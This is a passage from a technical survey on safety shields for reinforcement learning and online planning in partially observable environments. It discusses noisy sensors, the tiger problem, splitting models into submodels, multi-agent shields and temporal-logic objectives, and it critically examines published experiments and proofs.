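Recent experiments with other kinds of shields also support the general pattern. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) tests shields that adjust as the agent learns about unknown features of its environment, such as the braking distance of a train. Unshielded agents reached unsafe states during training and, in all but one environment, after it as well, while no shielded agent reached one at either stage.

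*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the risk of each action in each state and masks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In a world with lava, the unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early and had only a few violations. In another world, where the agent had to escape an adversary, the unshielded agent never learned an effective strategy, and the adversary kept catching it.

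These two works support the finding that a good reward does not make a learner safe. Because neither repeats the experiment with belief supports in the six grid worlds, they cannot confirm how much a shield speeds up learning when the agent has to track a belief support.

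## When noisy observations leave the region empty

The learners in the six grid worlds all started inside a winning region. If a sensor is noisy, there may be no winning support to start from, in which case the designer has no reach-avoid shield.

### Listening for the tiger

In the tiger problem, the tiger is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, with the treasure behind the other. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time and on the wrong side the other 15 percent.

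In the tiger problem, the agent can hear either sound whichever door the tiger is behind, so listening never removes a position from the support. Even after a hundred sounds from the left, the support still contains both positions. Opening either door can lead to the tiger, so a shield blocks both doors however long the agent listens. If the specification only requires avoiding the tiger, the starting support is winning, but the shield allows nothing except listening.

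The belief, by contrast, changes quickly. Suppose the agent listens until it has heard a fixed number more sounds from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer sounds.

| Lead before opening | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average number of listens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 33 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1 in 183 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 5,844 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 34 million | 14.3 |

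The shield is useless for this specification because no policy satisfies it, even one that uses the exact belief. Reducing the belief to its support therefore loses nothing here. Suppose a policy opens a door after n sounds. If the tiger is behind that door, those same sounds still occur with probability at least 0.15ⁿ, so the policy meets the tiger with positive probability, which the specification forbids. A policy that never opens a door never reaches the treasure.

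In *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the agent has no useful sensor. It can wait or commit. Waiting may move the environment from a first state to a second one. Committing leads to the goal from the second state and to a dead end from the first. The longer the agent waits before committing, the closer its chance of success gets to one, without ever reaching it. Asadi and colleagues call such problems limit-sure winning. Deciding whether a POMDP has this property is undecidable in general, but they prove that it becomes NP-complete if the designer fixes the amount of memory the policy can use.

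### A rare sound that is always right

A small change to the sensor makes the tiger problem winnable. In a variant by Belly and colleagues, listening gives the ordinary correct sound with probability 0.80 and the wrong one with probability 0.15. Otherwise, with probability 0.05, the agent hears a special sound that identifies the tiger's side with certainty.

The shield allows only listening until the special sound reduces the support to a single position, and then it allows the agent to open the correct door. The agent needs 20 listens on average, more than in any row of the table, but it almost surely finds the treasure and never meets the tiger. A support-based shield can therefore work with a sensor that is wrong 15 percent of the time, as long as some observations rule out a position. Without such observations, even a sensor that is right 99.99 percent of the time is useless to the shield.

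Belly and colleagues also show how to add such signals to any POMDP. In the extended model, each step has a small chance of revealing the new state. If no policy wins there, none wins in the original. A designer whose starting support is losing could use this to check whether noise is the cause. If that support becomes winning in the extended model, the sensor is the obstacle. If it stays losing, occasionally revealing the state is not enough, although revealing it at every step might be.

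### Four problems with learned sensors

Scarbro and Mangal (2026) compare shields for cases where the designer knows the transitions but has to estimate, from labelled samples, how often each state produces each observation. They test the shields on their versions of Obstacle and Refuel, and on TaxiNet and CartPole. In TaxiNet, an aircraft has to stay near the centre line while it taxis, and a neural network estimates its sideways offset and heading. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright.

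A controller trained by deep Q-learning proposed each action from the history. If the shield blocked the action, a random allowed one replaced it. In one set of runs, the simulator drew new observation probabilities at every step, at random from within the confidence intervals estimated from the data. In a second, adversarial set, it used fixed probabilities within those intervals, optimised to make as many runs as possible fail or get stuck.

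They compared the support-based shield with shields that use probabilities. The single-belief shield tracks one belief and allows an action if it is safe with probability at least β. The envelope shield applies this test to every belief compatible with the data. For the first set, the table shows the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck or stayed safe, with β chosen to give the fewest failures.

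| Problem | States | Observations | Support-based | Single belief | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 9 / 91 / 0 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too slow |
| Refuel | 344 | – | too many supports | 0 / 84 / 16 | too slow |

In TaxiNet, the computation found no winning support because one reading fits several positions on the runway that need different steering corrections. The other shields kept about half of the runs safe, but a quarter to a third failed within 20 steps, which is too many for an aircraft. If a stuck aircraft can stop and wait for a human, the support-based shield may be the better choice, since it shows the designer that no guarantee is possible with this sensor.

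With a lower threshold, fewer runs get stuck and more are safe, but more also fail. In Obstacle, the single-belief shield achieved its highest share of safe runs, 42 percent, at a threshold where 30 percent failed.

The support-based shield did well only on CartPole, where the observations nearly identify the state, so the supports stay small. But all the shields that Scarbro and Mangal could run there did about equally well, so the result shows only that supports are good enough when the sensor is informative.

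The program fails on Refuel because it searches explicitly, which the solver loop avoids. But even if the loop could finish on this version, the starting support might be losing, because the new observations hide how close the agent is to crashing or running out of fuel.

### Why a sound shield let some runs fail

A correct support-based shield never lets the agent enter a forbidden state. But in the first set of runs, two of 200 failed in Obstacle, three in CartPole and 18 in TaxiNet.

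One likely cause is that the shield and the simulator used different models of the sensor. Scarbro and Mangal computed the shield from point estimates, the observed frequencies in the samples. If a reading never occurred in the samples for a state, it has probability zero there in the shield's model. The simulator's probabilities were drawn from confidence intervals, which extend above zero even for a reading that never occurred. With 100 samples of a state and 95 percent confidence, the interval for such a reading runs from 0 to 3.6 percent. The agent can therefore receive readings that are impossible in the shield's model.

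In the tiger problem, suppose a designer records ten sounds with the tiger on the left, and all ten come from the left. This happens about 20 percent of the time. Under the estimated model, a sound from the right then proves that the tiger is on the right. If the tiger is on the left and the agent mishears once, the support shrinks to the wrong position, and the shield allows the agent to open the fatal door.

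Carr and colleagues assume that the model has the right observations, so the guarantees they prove do not cover this case. A shield needs a condition on the sensor like the one on transitions: every reading that a state can actually produce must also be possible in the model.

The same mismatch can cause runs to get stuck, because the support becomes empty when the model rules out a reading in every possible state. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the stuck runs in Obstacle to overly coarse supports. Some may instead come from the wrong sensor model, but the reported rates don't distinguish between the two causes.

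The TaxiNet failures need a different explanation, because a shield with an empty region should block every run before its first action. They must have come from actions the shield did not filter or from runs that began in a failed state.

Building the support-based shield from the confidence intervals would restore the guarantee but make the shield useless. No finite number of samples can prove that a probability is exactly zero, so the upper end of each interval is positive. If the designer treats every reading with a positive upper bound as possible, every state can produce every reading, and observations never remove a state from the support. The designer has to take the model's zero probabilities from knowledge of how the sensor works, such as the fact that a contact switch cannot close unless something presses it.

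### Accepting a small risk

Scarbro and Mangal's envelope shield uses the probabilities of observations, not just whether they are zero. It starts from a shield for the fully observable problem, which lists the safe actions for each state. At run time it tracks a set of beliefs that contains every belief compatible with the history and the confidence intervals for the error rates. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every belief in the set. With known error rates and β = 0.95, such a shield would let the agent in the tiger problem open a door after a lead of two. If the intervals contain the true error rates, which holds with a chosen probability over the training data, a run stays safe for a fixed number of steps H with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is a lower bound on the probability that a safe action keeps the agent in the safe set for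 one step. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, this bound is only 36 percent for the 20 steps of TaxiNet. The envelope shield also takes about 83 milliseconds per step there, while the support-based shield takes about one microsecond.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested the method from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* on a simulated version of TaxiNet. The method replaces the network's single estimate with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen confidence, and blocks any action that is unsafe in at least one of them. This set resembles a support that ignores unlikely states. At 99.5 percent confidence, 85.5 percent of runs got stuck and 12.5 percent failed. At 95 percent confidence, none got stuck, but 75 percent failed.

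An earlier alternative works well on the tiger problem. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), a program learns from a planner's recorded runs how certain the agent should be before it opens a door, and the shield makes the agent listen until it is that certain. The shield helped more when the planner made more mistakes. But the correct policy for this problem is simple enough for such a rule to reproduce exactly, and an exact match is difficult to achieve in real-world problems.

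A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk, even for an agent that sees the state. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can enforce such a limit without restricting any acceptable policy. In their example, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and a fatal one. If the specification allows failure with probability 0.5, a policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states is acceptable, whichever state that is. A shield that does not restrict either of these policies has to allow both fatal actions, so it also allows a policy that always fails.

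This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because each fatal action violates the specification by itself. A support-based shield can therefore be both safe and as permissive as possible. For positive limits, Heck and colleagues construct shields that stay within the limit and become more permissive as they process more histories, but only for fully observable problems.

### Sensors that suit belief supports

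Whether a support-based shield works depends on which states remain possible after an observation and whether the same policy is safe from all of them. The number of different observations predicts this poorly. The cheese maze has six observations for 11 cells, and all 14 supports without a forbidden cell are winning, while TaxiNet has as many observations as states and no winning support.

Errors of limited size are therefore easier to handle than rare errors of any size. Suppose a position sensor in a long corridor is often wrong, but never by more than one cell. Each reading leaves at most three possible cells, and the agent can stay safe by keeping its distance from any danger. But if the sensor is almost always right and occasionally reports an arbitrary cell, no reading rules out any cell.

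Actions can sometimes make an agent certain of its state when its sensor cannot. If moves never fail and walls stop the agent, an agent anywhere in the five-cell corridor of the cheese maze can go west four times and know that it is in cell 1, without reading a sensor. If every move may fail, going west four times no longer guarantees that the agent is in cell 1.

When arbitrary errors are possible but extremely rare, a designer could leave them out of the model. The avoid guarantee then holds until the first such error. If the start is winning in the simplified model and the chance of an error is at most 0.0001 per step, the agent enters a forbidden state within 100 steps with probability at most 1 percent. With a misreading rate of 15 percent, as in the tiger problem, this bound exceeds 100 percent after seven steps.

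## Splitting a large model into smaller shields

Even with a good sensor, a model can be too large to compute its winning region in practice. The solver loop reaches its limit at around 10,000 states, or far fewer if most states look alike. A designer can handle larger models by splitting them into parts, computing a winning region for each part and combining the results at run time.

Splitting helps because smaller models have far fewer belief supports. The 8 × 8 Obstacle grid has about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ belief supports, while four overlapping parts with 37 states each have at most 4 · 2³⁷ in total, about 5.5 × 10¹¹. The borders are difficult because a move that is safe in one part may lead to a dead end in the next.

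### One region for each room

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, explain their method using a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms of nine cells. A robot starts in the top-left corner and must reach a flag in the bottom-right corner without entering any of four obstacle cells. Each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2.

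The model of the top-left room contains its nine cells and the four cells outside it that a single move can reach. These outside cells are absorbing, which means that the robot can never leave them in this model. The algorithm then works backwards from the flag:

1. Compute a winning region for the room that contains the flag, using the solver loop.
2. In each neighbouring room's model, mark as goals the outside cells from which the finished region wins. Compute that room's region.
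3. Repeat this for the neighbours of every room whose region has changed, until no room gains new goals.

If the robot cannot win from a cell in the next room, that cell never becomes a goal for the current room. The cell is also absorbing, so the robot can't reach a goal from it, and the current room's winning region excludes it. The shield therefore blocks moves across the border into that cell.

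The combined region can be smaller than the region for the whole grid. In a second grid, Sheng and colleagues place obstacles around cell (1,4) (row 1, column 4), just inside the top-right room. From this cell, the robot may hit an obstacle at (1,6) if it goes east or one at (2,4) if it goes south. It can still win by going back west to (1,3) and then east again. With probability 0.2, the move east takes it past (1,4) to (1,5), from which it can reach the flag. Otherwise it lands in (1,4) and can try again, so if it can tell these cells apart, it succeeds after five attempts on average.

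The split computation misses this policy because every failed attempt crosses the border. In the top-left room, (1,3) is winning only if (1,4) is already a goal, and in the top-right room, (1,4) is winning only if (1,3) is already a goal, so neither can be found winning before the other. The solver loop fails on the vault with two levers for the same reason, but here the split causes the problem, since the loop finds the policy when it runs on the whole grid.

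Sheng and colleagues prove that the combined region is productive, but their proof assumes that any support made up of border goals is winning in the next room. This assumption can fail if border cells look alike, because two cells may each be winning separately while the support containing both is not, as in the tiger problem. A similar error occurs when the robot cannot tell whether it has crossed the border. In the old room's model, a robot that has crossed stays in the absorbing cell, while the real robot carries out its next action in the new room. These errors can leave the robot without an allowed action, but they can't send it into an obstacle, provided the shield tests the complete support that follows each action.

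### Shields inside an online planner

Sheng and colleagues use their regions to shield a planner instead of a learner. The planner, Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), chooses each action by simulating many possible futures from the current situation. It builds a tree of histories, estimates the average return of each action, and takes the best one. After the next observation, it plans again. It represents the belief by a set of sampled states, called particles, so it never has to calculate exact probabilities.

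A designer can apply the shield before or during the planner's simulations. Prior pruning removes the blocked actions at the current step before the simulations begin, much as *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* does with rules written by experts. The simulations may still include unsafe actions at later steps, so the planner can overrate an action whose estimated reward depends on moves the shield will later block. On-the-fly backtracking checks every simulated step and cuts off a branch as soon as its particles leave the winning region.

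Both can use either one region for the whole model or the smaller regions for its parts, which gives four variants. The table shows the average return over ten runs, where reaching the target earns 1,000. A dash means computing the region took longer than an hour.

| Model | States | No shield | Whole, prior | Whole, on-the-fly | Split, prior | Split, on-the-fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | 974 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
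| Refuel(6,8) | 272 | 861 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | −199 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample(6,3) | 4,157 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocksample(8,4) | 37,000 | 1,013 | – | – | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocksample(9,6) | 1.2 million | 1,008 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

No shielded run visited an unsafe state. Without a shield, the robot averaged between 0.5 and 192 such visits per run. The highest average was in Refuel(12,8). The average return there was −199 and each idle step lowers the return by 1, so the rover probably ran out of energy early and then stood still.

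On-the-fly backtracking gave higher returns than prior pruning in every model, often by a wide margin. In Refuel(9,6), prior pruning kept the rover safe but gave a return of about −260, so the rover rarely, if ever, reached its target. Among the models that both methods could solve, splitting clearly lowered the return only in Refuel(9,6), from 905 to 761 with on-the-fly backtracking. In the largest Rocksample model, even the better of the two shielded planners had only about half the return of the unshielded one.

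Sheng and colleagues call the shield's effect on planning time negligible. The effect was small in absolute terms, since every variant needed less than 1.5 seconds per step, but its relative size varied. The shield doubled planning time in Rocksample(6,3) but cut it from 0.84 to 0.14 seconds in Refuel(6,8) when it pruned before the search.

### Particles can miss a dangerous state

A set of particles contains only the states that the simulations produced, so it may omit part of the belief support. If an action leads to an obstacle with probability one in a million, 40,000 simulations of that action will miss the obstacle about 96 percent of the time. The shield then tests a set that is too small, which can make a dangerous action look safe but cannot make a safe action look dangerous.

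Sheng and colleagues mention this risk for prior pruning and recommend a sufficiently large set of particles, but no finite number of samples is certain to include every possible state. Their claim that on-the-fly backtracking is safe has the same weakness, because backtracking also checks only sampled successors.

Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, avoid the problem by storing the exact support in every node of the search tree. The program calculates each node's support from its parent's and uses the particles only to estimate returns. Their shield prevents a vehicle from running out of fuel and from entering situations where it can no longer reach its goal safely.

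In one test, an underwater vehicle with a noisy position sensor crosses a 12 × 12 grid while currents push it sideways. Unshielded POMCP kept the vehicle fueled in 8 percent of 100 runs and reached the target in 7 percent. With the shield, these rates rose to 100 and 92 percent, and the time per decision rose from 9.5 to 10.5 seconds.

In a second test, where an electric car drives through Manhattan, the shield made the planner slightly less likely to reach its destination. The unshielded planner arrived in 56 percent of runs and ran out of power in 1 percent. The shielded planner never ran out of power but arrived in only 50 percent. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the fastest route carries a small risk of an empty battery, as in the Refuel experiments with a tight step limit.

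These shields need a model of everything that moves, which a designer rarely has for pedestrians. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore build a new shield at each step. A neural network predicts where people will walk, and its recent errors determine how large a zone the robot must avoid around each predicted position. The robot avoids these zones with probability one for the next few steps. Because people may walk outside the zones, the method as a whole guarantees only that the robot keeps a safe distance with a chosen average probability, such as 95 percent.

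### Four quadrants of Obstacle

In their 2025 paper, Carr and colleagues split models for learners, using the example of Obstacle(8), an 8 × 8 grid in which a move covers one cell or, with probability 0.1, two. They cut the grid into four quadrants, and each quadrant's model also includes every cell outside it that can be reached from it in one move. These border cells are absorbing, as in the four-room method.

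Each submodel has its own shield. At run time, each shield receives the part of the support that lies in its quadrant, and the learner may take only actions that all the shields allow. For example, if the agent could be in either of the two upper quadrants, the shields for both quadrants must allow an action.

Carr and colleagues prove that this combination keeps the agent out of the forbidden states if the submodels together cover all states and include all possible starting states. The central step of the proof is that every state in the support belongs to some quadrant, whose model contains all the cells the agent can move to from that state. If an action could lead to a trap, that quadrant's shield blocks it.

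The theorem does not guarantee that any action remains. Suppose the agent is in cell A, at the right edge of the top-left quadrant, and cell X is immediately to its right. A trap lies exactly two cells from X in each of the four directions, so every action in X has a 10 percent chance of ending in a trap.

In the model of the top-left quadrant, X and the cell beyond it are absorbing cells without traps, so the top-left shield allows the agent to go right from A. The top-right shield does not restrict this move, because no state in the support lies in its quadrant yet. Once the agent is in X, the top-right shield blocks every action, so the combined shield does too. A shield for the whole grid would have blocked the move from A, because {X} is a losing support.

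The agent has not entered a trap, so the theorem holds, but the agent is stuck. A learner that calculates masked probabilities would divide by zero, because no action is left in the sum. If the program then falls back on a default action, the agent may enter a trap.

The combined shield can also become empty without a dead end like X. This can happen when the support contains one cell in each of two quadrants, and the only safe move is left from one cell and up from the other. Each cell is winning on its own, but their union is losing. The local shields do not detect this because each tests only the cell in its own quadrant.

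### Goals on the other side of the border

Each quadrant without an exit needs its own goals to make the agent reach the exit. Carr and colleagues draw a graph of which quadrants border each other. They then mark a quadrant's border cells as goals if the neighbouring quadrant has a path in this graph to the quadrant with the exit.

The graph shows only that some move leads from one quadrant to another, not that the agent can cross the next quadrant safely. It would make X a goal, although X is a dead end. Two quadrants can also have goal cells in each other. If traps cut off both upper quadrants from the lower half of the grid, the agent can still satisfy each one's local specification by moving to the other, so it could move between them forever.

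Working backwards from the exit, as Sheng and colleagues do, prevents both errors. X never becomes a goal because the top-right quadrant does not win from it, and neither upper quadrant receives any goals if the exit is out of reach. However, the program has to compute the regions in order and sometimes repeat a computation. Carr and colleagues can compute all their local shields in parallel, but they prove only the avoid guarantee, not that the agent reaches the exit.

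### Leaving a quadrant and returning

The avoid guarantee also depends on how the program tracks the support. Carr and colleagues describe two methods. In the one used in their formal definitions and algorithm, each submodel has its own state estimator, which processes the full history of actions and observations using only that submodel's transitions. They state that the local supports always add up to the support for the whole model.

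This is not true if the agent crosses a border and comes back. Suppose it moves one cell right, from cell C in the top-left quadrant to a harmless cell D, then one cell left, back to C. In the top-left model, D is absorbing, so the estimator still places the agent in D after the second move. The observation doesn't correct the mistake, because C and D look alike.

Suppose there is a trap directly below C. The top-left shield allows the agent to go down, because every action is harmless in the absorbing cell D. The top-right shield allows it too, because C is an absorbing border cell in its model. The agent can therefore enter the trap, which the theorem was supposed to rule out.

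The paper's section on running the shield describes a different method that solves this problem. One estimator tracks the support in the whole model, and the program passes each shield the support states in its part of the model. When the agent returns to C, the support contains C again, and the top-left shield blocks the move down. The proof of the avoid guarantee works with this method.

Splitting still reduces computation even with the whole support tracked, because the computationally demanding task is classifying the supports in advance, and the program does that separately for each part.

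### How much larger the models can be

Carr and colleagues chose every split by hand. They used four quadrants for Obstacle and Refuel. For Evade and Intercept they used 16 submodels, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. The table compares the total times for computing the shields, with a limit of 100,000 seconds.

| Model | States | States in a submodel | Whole model | Split model |
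|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 101 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | 145 | timeout | 1,605 s |
| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 651 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | 1,235 | timeout | 860 s |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 2,501 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | 7,121 | timeout | 1,609 s |
| Evade(16,2) | timeout | 14,501 | timeout | 9,601 s |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 4,705 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
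| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | 10,032 | timeout | 4,601 s |

The paper doesn't define the state counts for the split models, but those for Obstacle exactly match the size of a single submodel. Extending a quadrant of an N × N grid by two cells on its inner sides gives a square with sides of N/2 + 2 cells. Adding one more state, as in the full model, gives 101 states for N = 16 and 145 for N = 20. The two-cell border is a large share of a small grid. For Obstacle(6), each submodel has 26 states, compared with 37 in the original, and splitting increased the time from one second to two.

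On the larger models that both methods could solve, splitting was about four to seven times faster. It also solved models on which the unsplit computation timed out. Carr and colleagues say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but their table doesn't support this. Where the table gives both state counts, the largest model solved with splitting has between 1.6 and 5.1 times as many states as the largest solved without it.

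Evade(16,2) has no total because the full model timed out. Sixteen submodels of 14,501 states can cover at most 232,016 states, which is 22 times the size of the largest Evade model solved without splitting. In one case, Refuel(16,18), the split computation took 860 seconds, while the unsplit one was still unfinished after more than 100 times as long.

Sheng and colleagues' results fit the claim about size better. Without splitting, the largest Rocksample model they solved within an hour had 4,157 states. Splitting let them solve one with 1.2 million states, almost 300 times as many. How much a model gains from splitting therefore depends heavily on its structure. Carr and colleagues suggest that a program could look for parts with few transitions between them, for example by spectral clustering, but leave this to future work.

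### What splitting costs a learner

Split shields slowed learning in models small enough for a single shield. During training, 75 percent of runs succeeded with split shields and 90 percent with a single shield. After training, both reached 95 percent. Neither kind of shield allowed any violations.

Carr and colleagues explain that the split shields guide the agent to the goal less effectively during training. That would be expected if some local goals lead to dead ends or back to an earlier quadrant. The published rates do not separate runs that got stuck from runs that wandered until the time limit, so we cannot tell from them how often the combined shield was empty.

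In models too large for a single shield, learners with split shields clearly did better than unshielded ones. Splitting also allows training episodes to start in any submodel instead of only at the usual starting states. The agent can then practise the last part of a route before it has learned the first. With this training, learning converged after about 2,000 episodes instead of about 3,500. This training requires a simulator that can start anywhere, which a robot learning in the real world does not have.

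### Several agents with a shield each

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and so does the computation needed for a single shield covering all of them. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the state space among several shields, and agents switch shields when they cross a border. Both shields check each crossing in advance, so the shield on the far side can reject an unsafe entry. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) instead gives each agent its own shield, which may rely on guarantees about the other agents' behaviour.

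The problem is harder if the agents observe different things and cannot communicate. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) note in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that this problem is undecidable in general, so their algorithm sometimes fails even though suitable shields exist. The algorithm first computes the safe joint actions for each state as if one controller could see everything. It must then divide these into a separate list for each agent, so that every combination of the agents' choices is safe.

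In one example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only the first agent can tell the states apart. If the first agent always takes action 0, the second has no action that is safe in both states, because it would need action 0 in one and action 1 in the other. If the second agent always takes action 0, the first can take action 0 in one state and action 1 in the other. A SAT solver searches for a way to divide the safe actions among the agents that leaves each agent at least one action for every observation. This rules out the empty intersections that can occur with split models.

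Melcer and colleagues tested their shields on a 6 × 6 grid where each agent sees only adjacent cells unless it switches on a flashlight, which then has to recharge. When recharging took six steps, shields based on the current observation alone gave an average return of −24. Remembering one earlier observation raised this to 30, and remembering two raised it to 63. A shield with full information gave 77. Unshielded agents averaged 84 but had about 5.5 violations per 100 episodes. Remembering two earlier observations also increased the formula from about 15,000 variables to almost 26 million.

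Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how often local shields have no action left to allow. Each shield tracks the situations consistent with its agent's observations and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. They tested three randomly acting agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and seven free cells.

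| Shield | Range of vision | Collision | No action left | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield always allows at least one action, but often only staying in place. With the permissive shield, far more agents reach their targets, but agents get stuck in 41 percent of runs. Letting agents see one cell further almost eliminates these failures, because each agent then has fewer possible situations to guard against.

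## Objectives beyond reaching a goal and avoiding danger

A reach-avoid task ends when the agent reaches its goal, but many tasks continue indefinitely. A patrol robot must keep returning to the same places, and it may need to recharge between rounds. For some of these tasks, belief supports are still enough to compute a shield. For others, the agent has to remember more than its current belief support, or the exact probabilities matter.

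### From a temporal-logic task to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing such tasks. It combines statements about the current state with operators such as □ (always) and ◇ (eventually). For example, □◇A requires the agent to visit A infinitely often, while ◇□A requires it to eventually stay in A forever.

Suppose an agent in the cheese maze has to patrol between cells 1 and 5 and never enter cell 9 or 11. An automaton with three states, "cell 1 is next", "cell 5 is next" and "round complete", can track its progress. The automaton changes state when the agent reaches the cell it has to visit next. The agent meets the patrol requirement if the automaton enters "round complete" infinitely often.

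The designer then forms the product of the automaton and the POMDP. Each state of the product is a pair of a cell and an automaton state, so the maze has 33 states instead of 11. Actions move the agent as before, and the automaton updates its state according to the cell the agent enters.

Taking the product doesn't change the observations, so the agent may not know the automaton's state either. An agent that patrols between cells 1 and 5 recognises both and always knows which is next. If it had to patrol between the look-alike cells 2 and 4, it could reach one without knowing which, and so not know which to visit next. Its support in the product would then be {(2, "cell 4 is next"), (4, "cell 2 is next")}.

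An acceptance condition specifies which product states a successful run visits infinitely often. The table shows what Chatterjee and colleagues report for three common conditions. A parity condition assigns every state a number called its priority.

| Condition | What a run has to do | Are supports enough memory? | Is there an almost-sure policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | visit accepting states infinitely often | yes | EXPTIME-complete |
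| CoBüchi | visit bad states only finitely often | no | undecidable |
| Parity | have an even number as the highest priority it visits infinitely often | no | undecidable |

Parity conditions can express every LTL task. For coBüchi and parity conditions, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete if the policy may use only finite memory. Tasks that end, such as visiting three rooms in order, are ordinary reach-avoid problems in the product of the POMDP and the task's automaton.

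### Visiting a place again and again

The exact algorithm for reach-avoid specifications needs only one change to handle a Büchi condition. It has to find a path of at least one step to an accepting state from every pair of true state and support, including pairs that are already accepting, so that the agent can always return to an accepting state.

The shield follows from the region and needs no memory beyond the product support. If a policy always gives every allowed action a probability above some fixed ε, it almost surely visits accepting states infinitely often. In the patrol task, all 14 supports without a forbidden cell are winning whichever cell is next, and the shield blocks the same moves south as before.

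### When the support never changes

Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, study long-run average rewards. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the average over the infinite run must be 1 with probability 1. Their example has six states that the agent cannot tell apart, and it is equally likely to start in any of them. It earns 0 in Y and Y′ and 1 in the other four.

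| State | After action a | After action b |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Y | X or Z | X or Z |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′ | X′ or Z′ |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |

Both actions can lead to every state, so the support always contains all six states. A policy that depends only on the support must therefore use the same action probabilities at every step. The best such policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 and earns an average of 2/3.

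An agent that alternates between a and b does better. If it is in X when it takes a, it moves to X′, returns to X with b, and repeats this forever. The same happens with Z′ and Z. Each visit to Y or Y′ has an even chance of being the last, so the agent makes 4/3 such visits on average and then earns 1 at every step. This policy needs two memory states, but neither is part of the support.

The example also shows that supports are not enough for the coBüchi task of visiting Y and Y′ only finitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this remains true when failures are visible, by adding a state that has its own observation and that the environment can enter only from Y and Y′.

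The agent has to remember which states are now settled, meaning that it will never earn less than 1 again if the environment is in one of them. Before action a, these are X and Z′, and before action b, they are X′ and Z. Chatterjee and Chmelík store this as one bit per state, along with a second bit for whether the policy wins from that state and a list of the actions it may take. They prove that 2^(3|S|+|A|) memory states are enough if any finite-memory policy wins. For this example, including a separate initial state, the bound is about 8.4 million memory states.

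A region of supports gives no useful shield here, because it always allows both actions, and a learner that picks between them at random averages only 2/3. No single action is a mistake, because the agent can always start alternating later. A shield therefore has to store the settled states and eventually start blocking actions that lead out of them.

Chatterjee and Chmelík also show that the problem is undecidable if policies may use infinite memory. If the required average is below 1, it is undecidable even for finite-memory policies.

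The extra bits increase the running time. In experiments with robot tasks, Chatterjee and colleagues stored one settled bit for each state in the support, so n look-alike states gave up to 3ⁿ − 1 combinations instead of 2ⁿ − 1. In one maze, a task that required visiting two areas infinitely often took 34 seconds to solve. A similar task that also limited two other areas to finitely many visits took 608 seconds, although the two models had almost the same number of states before the program converted them. The program still solved small models quickly, taking less than 0.1 seconds on a repeating version of the eleven-cell cheese maze.

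### Observations that make supports sufficient

For parity conditions, Belly and colleagues assign each support the highest priority among its states. They again consider weakly revealing POMDPs, in which the support almost surely shrinks to a single state infinitely often under every policy.

They prove that, under this condition, policies that win in the belief-support MDP also win in the POMDP for every parity objective, not just for reaching a goal. The agent keeps returning to a known state, and from there each state in a recurring support has a fixed positive probability of being the true one. The environment therefore visits all of these states infinitely often, including the one with the highest priority. The six-state example violates the condition because its support never shrinks.

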